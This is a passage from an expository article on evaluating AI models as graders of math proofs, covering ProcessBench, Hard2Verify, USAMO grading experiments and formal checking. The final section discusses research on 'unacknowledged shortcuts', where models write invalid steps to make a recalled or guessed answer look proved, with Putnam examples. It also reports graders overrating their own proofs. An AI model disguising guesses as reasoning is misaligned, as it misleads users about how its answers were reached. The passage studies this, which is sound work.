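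It is also less certain which Omni-MATH answers were right. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) classifies 10.3% of ProcessBench as open-ended, meaning that a simple rule cannot check the answer. All of these problems come from the Omni-MATH portion and make up roughly a third of it. If Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted a wrong answer to one of them, the annotators would probably have found a real error in the solution, and the case would have inflated the process error rate.

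Finally, the newest of the twelve solvers date from September 2024, so the rates do not describe current models. The 51.8% figure is the share of right answers that this group of small and medium-sized open models reached by bad reasoning, not the share for language models in general.

### The F1 score

Researchers test a model grader on ProcessBench by giving it a problem and a solution. The grader must return the number of the first wrong step or report that there is none. For a flawed solution, it gets credit only if it returns the correct step number.

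Zheng and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for flawed and sound solutions, then combine the two in an F1 score. This is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2ab/(a + b), where a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b the accuracy on sound ones. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct located the first error in 19.0% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and correctly passed 96.3% of the sound ones. The ordinary average of 57.7% makes the model look like a respectable grader, even though it misses about four errors in five. Its F1 score is 2 × 19.0 × 96.3 / (19.0 + 96.3) = 31.7. A grader that approves everything would have an ordinary average of 50% and an F1 score of zero.

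Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that are reported). To avoid confusion, Pandit and colleagues call the ProcessBench measure "balanced F1".

A reader cannot judge from a high F1 score alone how far to trust a grader's approval, because that also depends on how common flawed solutions are. Suppose a grader passes 90% of sound solutions and wrongly passes 20% of flawed ones. If 3.5% of solutions are flawed, as among those with right answers on GSM8K, fewer than 1% of the solutions it passes will be flawed. That share rises to 19% if 51.8% are flawed, as on Omni-MATH.

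### Scores on ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of grader in 2024. Critics are general language models prompted to check the solution, and they can reason in writing before they answer. Step-scoring models, usually called process reward models, are trained for the task and typically give each step a score without written analysis.

The critics did better than the step-scoring models. OpenAI's o1-mini came first with an average F1 of 87.9 over the four problem sets, followed by QwQ-32B-Preview with 71.5 and GPT-4o with 61.9. The best step-scoring model then available averaged 42.1. Another that the team trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, averaged 56.5.

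The labels used to train the weaker step-scoring models are part of the explanation. Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd used a language model to continue each partial solution several times, and scored the last step by how often the continuations reached the right answer. This method gives an invalid step a good score whenever a model can recover from it or ignore it, as has already happened once in any solution that contains an invalid step but reaches the right answer.

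The method should therefore produce graders that are especially poor at finding invalid steps behind right answers. Zhang and colleagues tested step-scoring models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but invalid steps. Their own largest model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, did best. They report its average accuracy as 58.1%, but this gives the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Pooling all the cases gives 342 correct out of 521, or 66%.

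Subtracting these results from the scores on all flawed solutions gives the accuracy on solutions with wrong answers. The table shows this accuracy for the three harder sets and omits GSM8K because seven cases are too few.

| Step-scoring model | Source of its training labels | First error found, right answer (514 solutions) | First error found, wrong answer (1,500 solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations, kept only where a model grader agreed | 66% | 69% |
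| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations, kept only where a model grader agreed | 56% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 33% | 38% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Continuations | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 4% | 11% |

All five models were worse at finding errors when the final answer was right, but for four of them the gap was only 2 to 5 points. The fifth, which learned from continuations alone, was about three times as likely to find the error when the answer was wrong as when it was right. This fits the suspicion about the labels, but Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B learned from the same kind of labels and did about equally badly whether the answer was right or wrong, so the labels cannot fully explain the gap.

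### Errors that the model takes back

Researchers still use ProcessBench in 2026, mainly to compare small specialised graders. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 75.8 for a step-scoring model with 14 billion parameters. The highest score in its comparison is still o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024, but the comparison includes no leading general model from 2025 or 2026. A low ranking for critics or step-scoring models in such a table therefore doesn't show what the best current models can do.

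Some of this newer research questions the convention of labelling the first error, since an answer does not rest on a mistake that the model has withdrawn. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that methods built around the first error treat everything after it as invalid. Their model instead estimates two probabilities for each step: a, that the step breaks an argument that was sound until then, and b, that it repairs one that was broken. If the argument was sound with probability p before the step, then afterwards it is sound with probability

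p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose a bad step has reduced p to 0.1, and the model then writes a correction with a = 0 and b = 0.8. The new probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Under the first-error convention, b is always zero, so p would stay at 0.1 and no later step could raise it.

This change made little difference on ProcessBench, where the model scored 65.8 with repairs and 64.5 without them. ProcessBench solutions are short, averaging between five and nine steps, and probably contain few corrections. Repairs should matter more in long reasoning traces, where annotators need a rule for errors that the model withdraws.

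Zhang, Jiao and colleagues let the grader read the rest of the solution before it judges a step. Without the later steps, their grader located the first error in 49.2% of cases and misplaced it in 37.6%. With them, it misplaced the error in 15.7%. They attribute the improvement largely to better handling of detours, which are exploratory steps that look like errors until the model corrects or uses them.

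When a proof's final answer is right, a grader that reads ahead before judging a step may excuse an invalid step because the later ones work out. Their success is evidence that the step was useful, but not that it was valid. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct value, 1/4, even though the cancellation is invalid. A grader should treat an error as withdrawn only if the proof's text withdraws it.

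### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify because ProcessBench had become too easy to test graders of stronger models' proofs. They collected 80 problems from ten competitions, all made public in 2024 or later. Nearly half came from the IMO Shortlists, and the rest came from competitions including the Putnam and the USAMO. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one proof per problem, in numbered steps. The team removed proofs with formatting problems or a few overlong steps, which left 200. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended questions.

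Fifty-two annotators worked on the proofs, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each proof went through an initial grading and three rounds of review. A proof took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Their use of language models is a small weakness in a test of language models, since an annotator and a grader who consult similar models may overlook the same error.

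The Hard2Verify annotators labelled every step, not just the first wrong one, and marked any step that depends on an error as incorrect. For example, a proof that begins with 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8 has two incorrect steps. School examiners, by contrast, often give credit for correct working from a wrong number. Annotators also had to check that every theorem a step cites applies, and that any case the proof dismisses as "similar" really is similar.

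Of the 1,860 steps, 780 (42%) were incorrect. The published accuracy rates imply that only 42 of the 200 proofs (21%) were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote just 4 fully correct proofs out of 72, although more than half its steps were correct.

The 158 flawed proofs contain 780 incorrect steps, nearly five each. Many of these steps are incorrect only because they depend on an earlier incorrect step, so there are fewer than 780 separate mistakes. The share of proofs that are flawed, 158 out of 200 (79%), is not a process error rate, because it covers all the proofs, whatever their final answers, and most of the problems have no answer to check separately.

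### How well models find the errors

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders. The table gives results for five of them when prompted directly for the first incorrect step. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Grader | Sound proofs passed (of 42) | First error located (of 158) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 99 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 33 | 78 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 83 | 52.5 |
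| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 41 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 | 2 | 2.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, but on these proofs it marked nearly every step as correct and located two errors. Weaker graders generally failed in the same way. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best step-scoring model on right answers, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3.

Pandit and colleagues are too harsh in describing a score of 37.3 as well below random guessing, which they set at 50. A grader that called half the proofs flawed at random, and then picked one of nine steps at random, would correctly judge about 50% of the sound proofs but only about 6% of the flawed ones, giving it an F1 score of roughly 10.

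GPT-5's F1 score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when the prompt asked for a verdict on every step and the researchers took the first "incorrect" as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but some weaker models got worse. According to the published rates, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed proofs with this prompt, but its first "incorrect" was on the step the annotators chose in only 107. In the other 41, it objected first to a different step. Those 41 verdicts may be good enough for someone who only wants to reject bad proofs, but they are wrong for anyone studying which step a right answer depends on.

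Errors of generalisation were easy to miss. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a claim for all inputs but proved it for only one value. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap, but a human annotator caught it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs. Every grader found errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's proofs.

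Pandit and colleagues also compared how often each model wrote correct steps with how often it judged them correctly, and found that judging was almost always easier. The test is lenient, because a model can score as well at judging as at writing without checking anything. If 60% of its steps are correct and it approves every one, it agrees with the annotators 60% of the time.

For newer models, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports Hard2Verify scores for judging every step, an easier task than naming the first error. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 69.4. Pandit and colleagues had reported 85.8 for GPT-5 and 83.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same task. Gemini probably didn't become so much worse at checking proofs between versions, and a difference in prompts or settings is a better explanation. The two sets of scores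 should therefore not be ranked together. The 2026 scores also don't include GPT-5.5, which scored 98% on that year's USAMO.

### Reading a proof more than once

A model may catch errors in one reading of a proof that it misses in another, but the benefit of repeated readings depends on how they are combined. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B read each proof quickly up to 16 times and took a majority vote on each step, which gave no meaningful improvement. Letting models think longer in a single reading helped much more, raising gpt-oss-120B's score for judging every step from 61.5 at the lowest setting to 74.6 at the highest.

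Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, combined eight readings by GPT-5.4 mini under a stricter rule than majority vote, counting a step as incorrect if any reading objected to it. This caught about 90% of the incorrect steps in Hard2Verify. If each reading has a 40% chance of catching an error, a majority will usually miss it, but the chance that at least one of eight independent readings catches it is 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a 2% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound step becomes 15% over eight readings. Readings by the same model are not really independent, so both effects are smaller in practice.

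To reduce false alarms, Barkallah and colleagues have the model rewrite the proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then check the blocks one at a time. In one proof for a problem from the 2024 IMO, an early result shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. With the early result written out beside the lemma, the grader flagged the error. Over eight readings, checking blocks wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof than checking the original text, and found about as many of the real errors.

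Errors in research mathematics are harder to find. The same team collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of these known errors after eight readings, even with the proofs in blocks. The team also used 16 proofs from First Proof on which expert referees had agreed, containing 24 errors in total. To get credit, a grader had to locate an error and explain what was wrong, whereas on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify it can get credit for pointing to the right passage for a bad reason. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors identified by the referees when it read the blocks once, and 54% when it read the original proofs. With either version, about a quarter of its objections matched nothing in the referees' reports.

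## Letting a model grade the proof

Grading proofs by hand is slow and expensive. In a test by Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5 graded 292 proofs for about $118, or 40 cents each. A researcher can grade thousands of proofs at that price, but the grades are useful only if they are right.

A model grader is given the problem and the proof, and may also be given a reference solution, a marking scheme, or the known final answer. It can return a verdict (correct or incorrect) or a score. Both the extra material and the output format affect how easily an invalid proof with a correct final answer passes.

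### The 2025 USAMO experiment

After their human judges had finished, Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini, o4-mini, and Claude 3.7 grade the same USAMO proofs. Each model received the marking scheme, a solution the team had verified, and an example of a graded proof.

The human judges gave OpenAI's o1-pro an average of 1.2 points out of 42 for its proofs. For the same proofs, o4-mini gave 12.8 points, o3-mini 19.3 and Claude 3.7 21.0. Both o3-mini and Claude 3.7 often awarded points for false or unjustified reasoning, which inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. The inflation was greatest when o3-mini graded its own proofs, giving them 19.5 points where the human judges gave 0.9.

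The inflation was uneven and changed the models' ranking. QwQ, which human graders had given 1.2 points, got o3-mini's highest total, 23.8, while the May version of DeepSeek-R1, which human graders had ranked first with 12.6, got only 18.4. These grades may partly reflect presentation. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simple solutions were easy for the grader to follow, and that Grok 3 and Flash-Thinking lost points because theirs were disorderly.

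The marks from o4-mini were closer to the human ones, but it gave OpenAI models 41.3% more points, measured against the human marks. Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more, and o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer.

These graders date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models grade proofs. But the graders had a marking scheme and a reference solution, so a lack of information cannot explain their failure.

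### What the grader sees

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, varied the information given to the grading models. Five experts scored 435 model-written competition proofs from 0 to 7, and six models then scored the same proofs under four conditions. The table shows the models' average score minus the experts' average score, so a negative number means that the model was stricter.

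| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| o4-mini | 1.57 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

Given only the problem and the proof, all six graders were too generous, especially to bad proofs. On proofs that the experts had scored from 0 to 2, o3 gave an average of 1.7 extra points. Without a marking scheme, a grader has to work out how much of the problem a proof has solved. On Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO, for instance, a solution with the right answer and only the easy half of the proof may look nearly finished unless a marking scheme specifies how many points that half is worth.

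A reference solution helped less than a marking scheme, and it can do harm by supplying an argument that the proof lacks. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways in which graders pass flawed proofs. They repeat the bad reasoning and endorse it, or they invent the missing justification and treat it as part of the proof. A grader with a reference solution can copy the justification instead of inventing it. This may be why all six graders in the table became more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, when they received the reference solution as well as the marking scheme, though Ma and colleagues did not test that explanation. One prompt in the study by Naik and colleagues makes use of this tendency to fill gaps. It asks the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repairs are more than trivial.

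A reference solution can also take a different route from the proof, so *RefGrader* (2025) sorts several reference solutions into groups and grades each proof against the most similar group. Both the reference solution and the marking scheme improved its grading.

A marking scheme can itself lead to grading errors. Ma and colleagues found that their best grader sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the scheme's structure but whose central claims were false. It also mistook fatal errors for small gaps in justification. The reported figures are something of a best case, because the model used the same scheme as the human experts. It agreed with them less when it used a different scheme for the same problem.

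The known final answer is the easiest aid to give a grader, and it lets even a weak one reject wrong answers. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a filter. The open model gpt-oss-120B first compares the final answer with the key, then checks that every step follows. The filter was right on 93.5% of 200 random solutions, judged against GPT-5.4 with people settling the disagreements. That figure covers both checks together, so it doesn't show how often the second check accepts a bad proof of a right answer.

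### A verdict or a score

The wording of the prompt largely determines how strict a model is when it judges whether a proof is correct. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts on proofs that people had graded. Under the strictest prompt, which required a step-by-step evaluation, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. That prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect proofs) by 27.3%.

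A grader that gives scores can find a fatal gap and still award 5 out of 7, which looks like near success. But scores are more useful than verdicts for ranking proofs. When Ma and colleagues had o3 choose the best of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7 when it scored the proofs and 2.48 when it only gave verdicts. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. The scoring version had some advantage because it used the median of five readings.

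The choice between a verdict and a score may also explain why studies seem to disagree about whether reference solutions help graders. Dekoninck and colleagues asked for verdicts and found that adding the official solution had no significant effect, changing accuracy by −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points depending on the model. A grader can reject a proof after finding one serious error, but scoring it also requires deciding how much credit the partial progress deserves, and context helps more with that.

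Researchers often report how well a grader's scores correlate with human scores. Correlation reveals erratic grading but not leniency, since a grader that scored every proof 2 points higher than humans did would still have a perfect correlation. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), one reading by a small Nemotron model had a correlation of 0.56 with human marks on 90 proofs. Averaging five readings raised the correlation to 0.73, and averaging in the scores of two Gemini models raised it above 0.8.

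### Verdicts at the human level

Dekoninck and colleagues tested graders on 292 proofs from their Open Proof Corpus. Only 36% were correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would have been right 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse, at 61.4%.

GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs in one reading, and on 90.8% by majority vote over five. The corpus's human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. The figures are comparable because each measures agreement with a human verdict that may itself be wrong. With 292 proofs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so GPT-5 was roughly level with the human judges. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the contrast with the USAMO experiment to newer models, a wider range of problems, clearer prompts and the easier task of giving a verdict.

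The team also tested how well four models judged their own proofs. All except Qwen3-235B-A22B did worse on these than on proofs by the other models. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of the whole test set.

Lower accuracy could mean that a model overrates its own proofs or underrates them. Scores collected by Ma and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro is too lenient with its own. It overrated them by 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and slightly underrated o3's. But the other two graders also overrated Gemini's proofs, o3 by 0.31 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 0.96, so some of the excess probably comes from how convincing Gemini's bad proofs are. o3 underrated its own proofs by 0.37 points. It is safer to use a different model to grade a proof than the one that wrote it, though the second model may be misled by the same things.

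### Errors planted in correct proofs

In October 2026 a harder test produced much less agreement. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO, such as a lemma applied without justification. They matched each error to a deduction in the marking scheme. Much of the text in the resulting 48 flawed proofs is sound, so a grader that skims may miss the errors.

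The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 4-point gap counts 16 times as much as a 1-point gap. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

Most of the models examined in detail graded too generously. With full information and a majority vote over 16 readings, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.15 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few. The problems and their solutions had been public since 2025, which should have made grading easier for newer models.

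Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also automated it. Claude Opus 4.6 receives a correct solution, its marking scheme and a target score, and writes a version flawed enough to earn that score. It then criticises and revises the proof until it accepts it twice in a row. Experts graded a sample of 50 such proofs and came within a point of the target 83% of the time. Graders found these proofs somewhat easier to mark than those with errors planted by people.

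To reduce over-grading, the team had the model argue for each score from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair the arguments were, rating those for the most promising scores more often. Kimi-K2.5's over-grading fell from 2.15 points to 0.20 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 1.38 to 0.34, but Qwen3.5-27B became too strict by almost a point. Arguing for a low score may help a model find errors that it would miss in a single reading.

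### Does a right answer hide the error?

No published test appears to compare how often graders miss errors in full competition proofs with right final answers and in those with wrong ones. On the shorter solutions in ProcessBench, most step-scoring models were only slightly worse at finding errors when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. Two newer studies address a similar question, but their problems are partly or entirely from science.

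*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and gave graders the known answer. In one example, a solution finds the area of a circle of radius 2 using the formula for its circumference, 2πr. The result, 4π, is correct because 2πr and πr² are equal when r = 2. On solutions with a right answer and a flawed derivation, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct verdict 45.9% of the time, compared with 81.6% over the whole collection. CompassVerifier, a model built to compare final answers, was correct on 4.7% of these solutions, compared with 73.3% overall.

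The collection makes grading look harder than it is, because Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which gpt-oss-120B had given mixed verdicts over eight readings. Their prompt was also lenient, telling the grader to presume the reasoning correct unless it found a fundamental error. They do not give a separate figure for flawed solutions with wrong answers.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) separate solutions with wrong answers from those with right answers but faulty reasoning. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 hard physics questions, and identified the first false step in each solution. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 had a right answer with an error in the reasoning. Eight graders then read every solution, with and without the correct answer.

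| | Wrong answer (83 solutions) | Right answer, flawed reasoning (24 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged without the known answer | about 65% | about 52% |
| Flagged with the known answer | about 95% | about 44% |

These percentages follow from the published averages. Giving graders the known answer made them much better at flagging wrong answers, but did not appear to help with right ones. The fall from 52% to 44% could be due to chance, as there were only 24 such solutions.

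The gap between 65% and 52% is weak evidence that a right answer hides errors, because the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24 solutions. In the others, the model repaired the error, made it in a side remark, or made a numerical slip that didn't change the answer.

To avoid this difficulty, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only the supplied answer. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the graders that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the graders were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given none. Strong graders were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions when given no answer and 19% when given the false one. Graders often stopped reporting errors they were able to find. In 98 of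 the 177 cases where a grader had pinpointed the first error without being given an answer, it passed the solution when given the false one.

Conversely, the graders flagged sound solutions more often when the team supplied a false answer alongside them. The flag rate rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new objections were to a step in the middle of the reasoning. Because the solution's conclusion differed from the supplied answer, the graders reported errors that did not exist.

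Anyone using a model to look for invalid steps behind right answers should therefore run it at least once without giving it the known answer. A high overall score doesn't show that a grader catches these errors. In this study, a program that only compared final answers would have caught none of them, yet its balanced accuracy would have been 89%, higher than the 80% the graders averaged when given the known answer.

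### Checking one block at a time

Another way to stop a correct ending from influencing the grader is to hide it. Pseudo-formalization, Barkallah and colleagues' method of splitting a proof into blocks, largely does this, although they designed it because models check short texts more reliably than long ones.

When a model rewrites a proof as blocks, it records which blocks use which conclusions. These dependencies may not form a loop, so a circular argument cannot pass. When the grader checks a block, it assumes that any earlier conclusions the block cites are true, since it checks those in their own blocks. Finally, a model collects the objections and decides which ones matter, based on how strict the user wants the grading to be.

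A grader checking a lemma in this way is given the results the lemma relies on, but not the later steps that rely on the lemma, so it can't infer that the lemma is sound because the proof reaches the right answer. Whether this reduces missed errors in proofs with right answers in particular is untested.

The rewriting is the method's weak point, because a model that has to state every premise may add one that the original never established and so repair the proof by accident. The method therefore includes comparing the rewrite with the original, and its results got worse when the team left out that step. Working in blocks helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 that the team tried on research papers with known errors, so the benefit is not limited to weak graders.

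### What a formal checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every statement in it has one exact meaning, and Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules, so confident wording and a familiar final answer don't affect the result. If Lean accepts a formal proof, the proof is valid.

That guarantee applies to the formal proof of the formal statement. When someone has translated a written proof into Lean, a reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the problem and that the formal argument matches the written one. If the translator filled a gap in the written proof, the Lean proof can be valid even though the written proof is not. A failed translation doesn't show that the written proof is wrong either, because, as Barkallah and colleagues point out, existing formal libraries lack much of modern research mathematics,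 and formalizing a research result can take experts months or years.

Lean also does not show how a model found its result. It will confirm by routine calculation that 16/64 equals 1/4, whether the model divided the numerator and denominator by 16 or struck out the 6s. It would reject the general rule that a shared digit can be struck out, but only if someone wrote that rule down as a step.

Some tests give the model the final answer. Dekoninck and colleagues used formal versions of Putnam problems for comparison. These include the answer in the statement to be proved, so the researchers added it to the ordinary versions too. A valid proof of such a statement shows that the answer is right, but it is no evidence that the model could have found it.

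## Telling an unacknowledged shortcut from an ordinary mistake

An invalid step makes a proof invalid even when the final answer is right, but it doesn't show why the model wrote the step. The model may have reasoned badly and reached the right answer by luck, like someone who thinks striking out the 6s is a valid way to simplify 16/64 to 1/4. Or it may have recalled or guessed the answer and written the step to make the argument look complete.

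Arcuschin and colleagues searched solutions to Putnam problems for steps that cover a gap in this way. They posted the study in 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They count such a step as an unacknowledged shortcut only if the model also classifies it as illogical when given the step in a separate conversation. An error that the model cannot detect would therefore not count.

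### How the study found its cases

The problems came from PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, 326 of which had written solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether reaching the right conclusion to each problem would be strong evidence of having solved it. A problem that states a result and asks for a proof fails this test, because anyone can copy the result. The filter left 215 problems.

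Six models attempted the problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B Preview are thinking models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. The other three were non-thinking models from the same developers, namely Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 72B. A model grader, told to ignore the steps, compared each final answer with the reference answer, and the team kept only the solutions with correct answers.

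A model then split each solution into steps and listed the critical ones. A critical step establishes something the final answer needs, or does a calculation that the answer uses. Checks, dead ends and unused remarks don't count. Whether a step is critical depends on the argument as written, so a step can be critical even if it played no part in the internal computation of the model that wrote the solution.

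Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking answered eight yes-or-no questions about each critical step. The questions covered whether the mathematics was correct, whether the step supported the final answer, and whether it looked like a shortcut. A step became a candidate only if all eight answers fitted the definition. An author then read every solution that contained a candidate and decided whether to count it.

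That last decision is the hard one, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that it was subjective. A prompt from a companion experiment in the same paper suggests where they drew the line. In it, they instruct the grader to flag only clear logical errors and to pass over any step whose fault takes more than one inference to see, because such a step could be merely a mistake. In practice, then, only blatant errors count as shortcuts. This rule is reasonable for a strong model, which should rarely make blatant errors by accident, but it works less well for a weak model, which may do so.

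It also matters whether the graders read the thinking models' traces or their write-ups, since a model could admit a guess in one and leave it out of the other. Arcuschin and colleagues count a step as a shortcut only if the model doesn't admit to it in the same reasoning trace. They clearly graded traces in the companion experiment, some of them more than 500 lines long, but it is less clear that they did so in the shortcut study. The passage they print from Claude with thinking is tidy prose followed by the heading "Conclusion", which is typical of a write-up. If the graders saw only write-ups from that model, its five shortcuts may include some that it admitted in its traces.

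### Four solutions with right answers

Problem A1 of the 2024 Putnam asks which positive integers n allow positive integers a, b and c to satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking first tried to show that n = 1 works, using a = 3, b = 2 and c = 2, but these values make the left side 12 and the right side 8. Claude had written the right side as 4(3), so c should have been 3. This is an ordinary slip, and changing one digit fixes it.

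For n = 2, Claude tried a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2 and found that the left side was 14, which is not a multiple of 4. It then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and ruled out every n ≥ 2. One failed triple does not rule out any value of n, and the solution contains neither the claimed examination nor the two separate arguments that a proof needs.

- For n = 2, suppose there are solutions and take the one with the smallest a. Since 3b² is divisible by 3, 2a² and 4c² leave the same remainder on division by 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so 2a² leaves 0 or 2, while 4c² leaves 0 or 1. Both remainders must be 0, so 3 divides a and c. Then 9 divides 2a² and 4c², and therefore 3b², so 3 divides b as well. Dividing a, b and c by 3 gives a solution with a smaller a, which is a contradiction.
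- For n ≥ 3, again take the solution with the smallest a. Since 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ − 2aⁿ is even, b is even and bⁿ is divisible by 8. Then 2aⁿ = 4cⁿ − 3bⁿ is divisible by 4, so a is even. Now 4cⁿ = 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ is divisible by 8, so c is even too, and halving all three numbers gives a smaller solution.

The second argument fails at n = 2, where b² is only guaranteed to be divisible by 4. Anyone who had actually examined the constraints would have run into this problem.

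Problem B4 of the 2015 Putnam asks for the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all triples of positive integers a, b and c that are the side lengths of a triangle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking began by summing over all triples of positive integers, which requires the value of 2 + 4 + 8 + …, a sum that grows without limit. Claude applied the formula for a geometric series, which holds only when the ratio between terms is between −1 and 1, and got 2/(1 − 2) = −2. Its solution contains no comment on getting a negative sum from positive numbers. Its final answer, 17/21, is correct.

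The invalid formula gives the right answer if applied consistently. Three positive integers fail to form a triangle when one is at least as large as the other two combined, so the sum over triangles is the sum over all triples minus three sums over failures, one for each integer that could be too large.

| Triples | Sum, using the invalid formula where needed |
|---|---|
| All | −1/4 |
| a ≥ b + c | −4/3 |
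| b ≥ a + c | 3/14 |
| c ≥ a + b | 5/84 |

The calculation is −1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21. The first two sums in the table diverge, but the errors in them cancel. For fixed b and c, the formula gives −2 as the sum of 2ᵃ over all a, and −2ᵇ⁺ᶜ as the sum over a ≥ b + c. The difference is 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ − 2, which is the sum of 2ᵃ for a from 1 to b + c − 1. A proof that used those finite sums from the start would be valid and hardly longer.

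Problem B5 of the 1988 Putnam asks for the rank of a skew-symmetric matrix with 2n + 1 rows, where each entry off the main diagonal is 1 or −1. Skew-symmetric means that reflecting the matrix in its main diagonal reverses every sign. The rank is 2n. It can't be higher, because a skew-symmetric matrix of odd size always has determinant zero, so a proof must show that some 2n × 2n block has a nonzero determinant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking argued that the block isn't zero, that its first 2 × 2 corner has a nonzero determinant, and that the determinant of the whole block is a perfect square. These claims are true, but they don't imply that the block's determinant is nonzero, because 0 is a perfect square. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix whose only nonzero entries are a 1 and a −1 in its first 2 × 2 corner has all three properties, but its determinant is zero.

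The missing argument is again short. Modulo 2, the block A equals J − I, where J is the all-ones matrix and I is the identity. Since J² = 2nJ, the square of J − I is (2n − 2)J + I, which equals I modulo 2. The determinant of A is therefore odd, so it cannot be zero.

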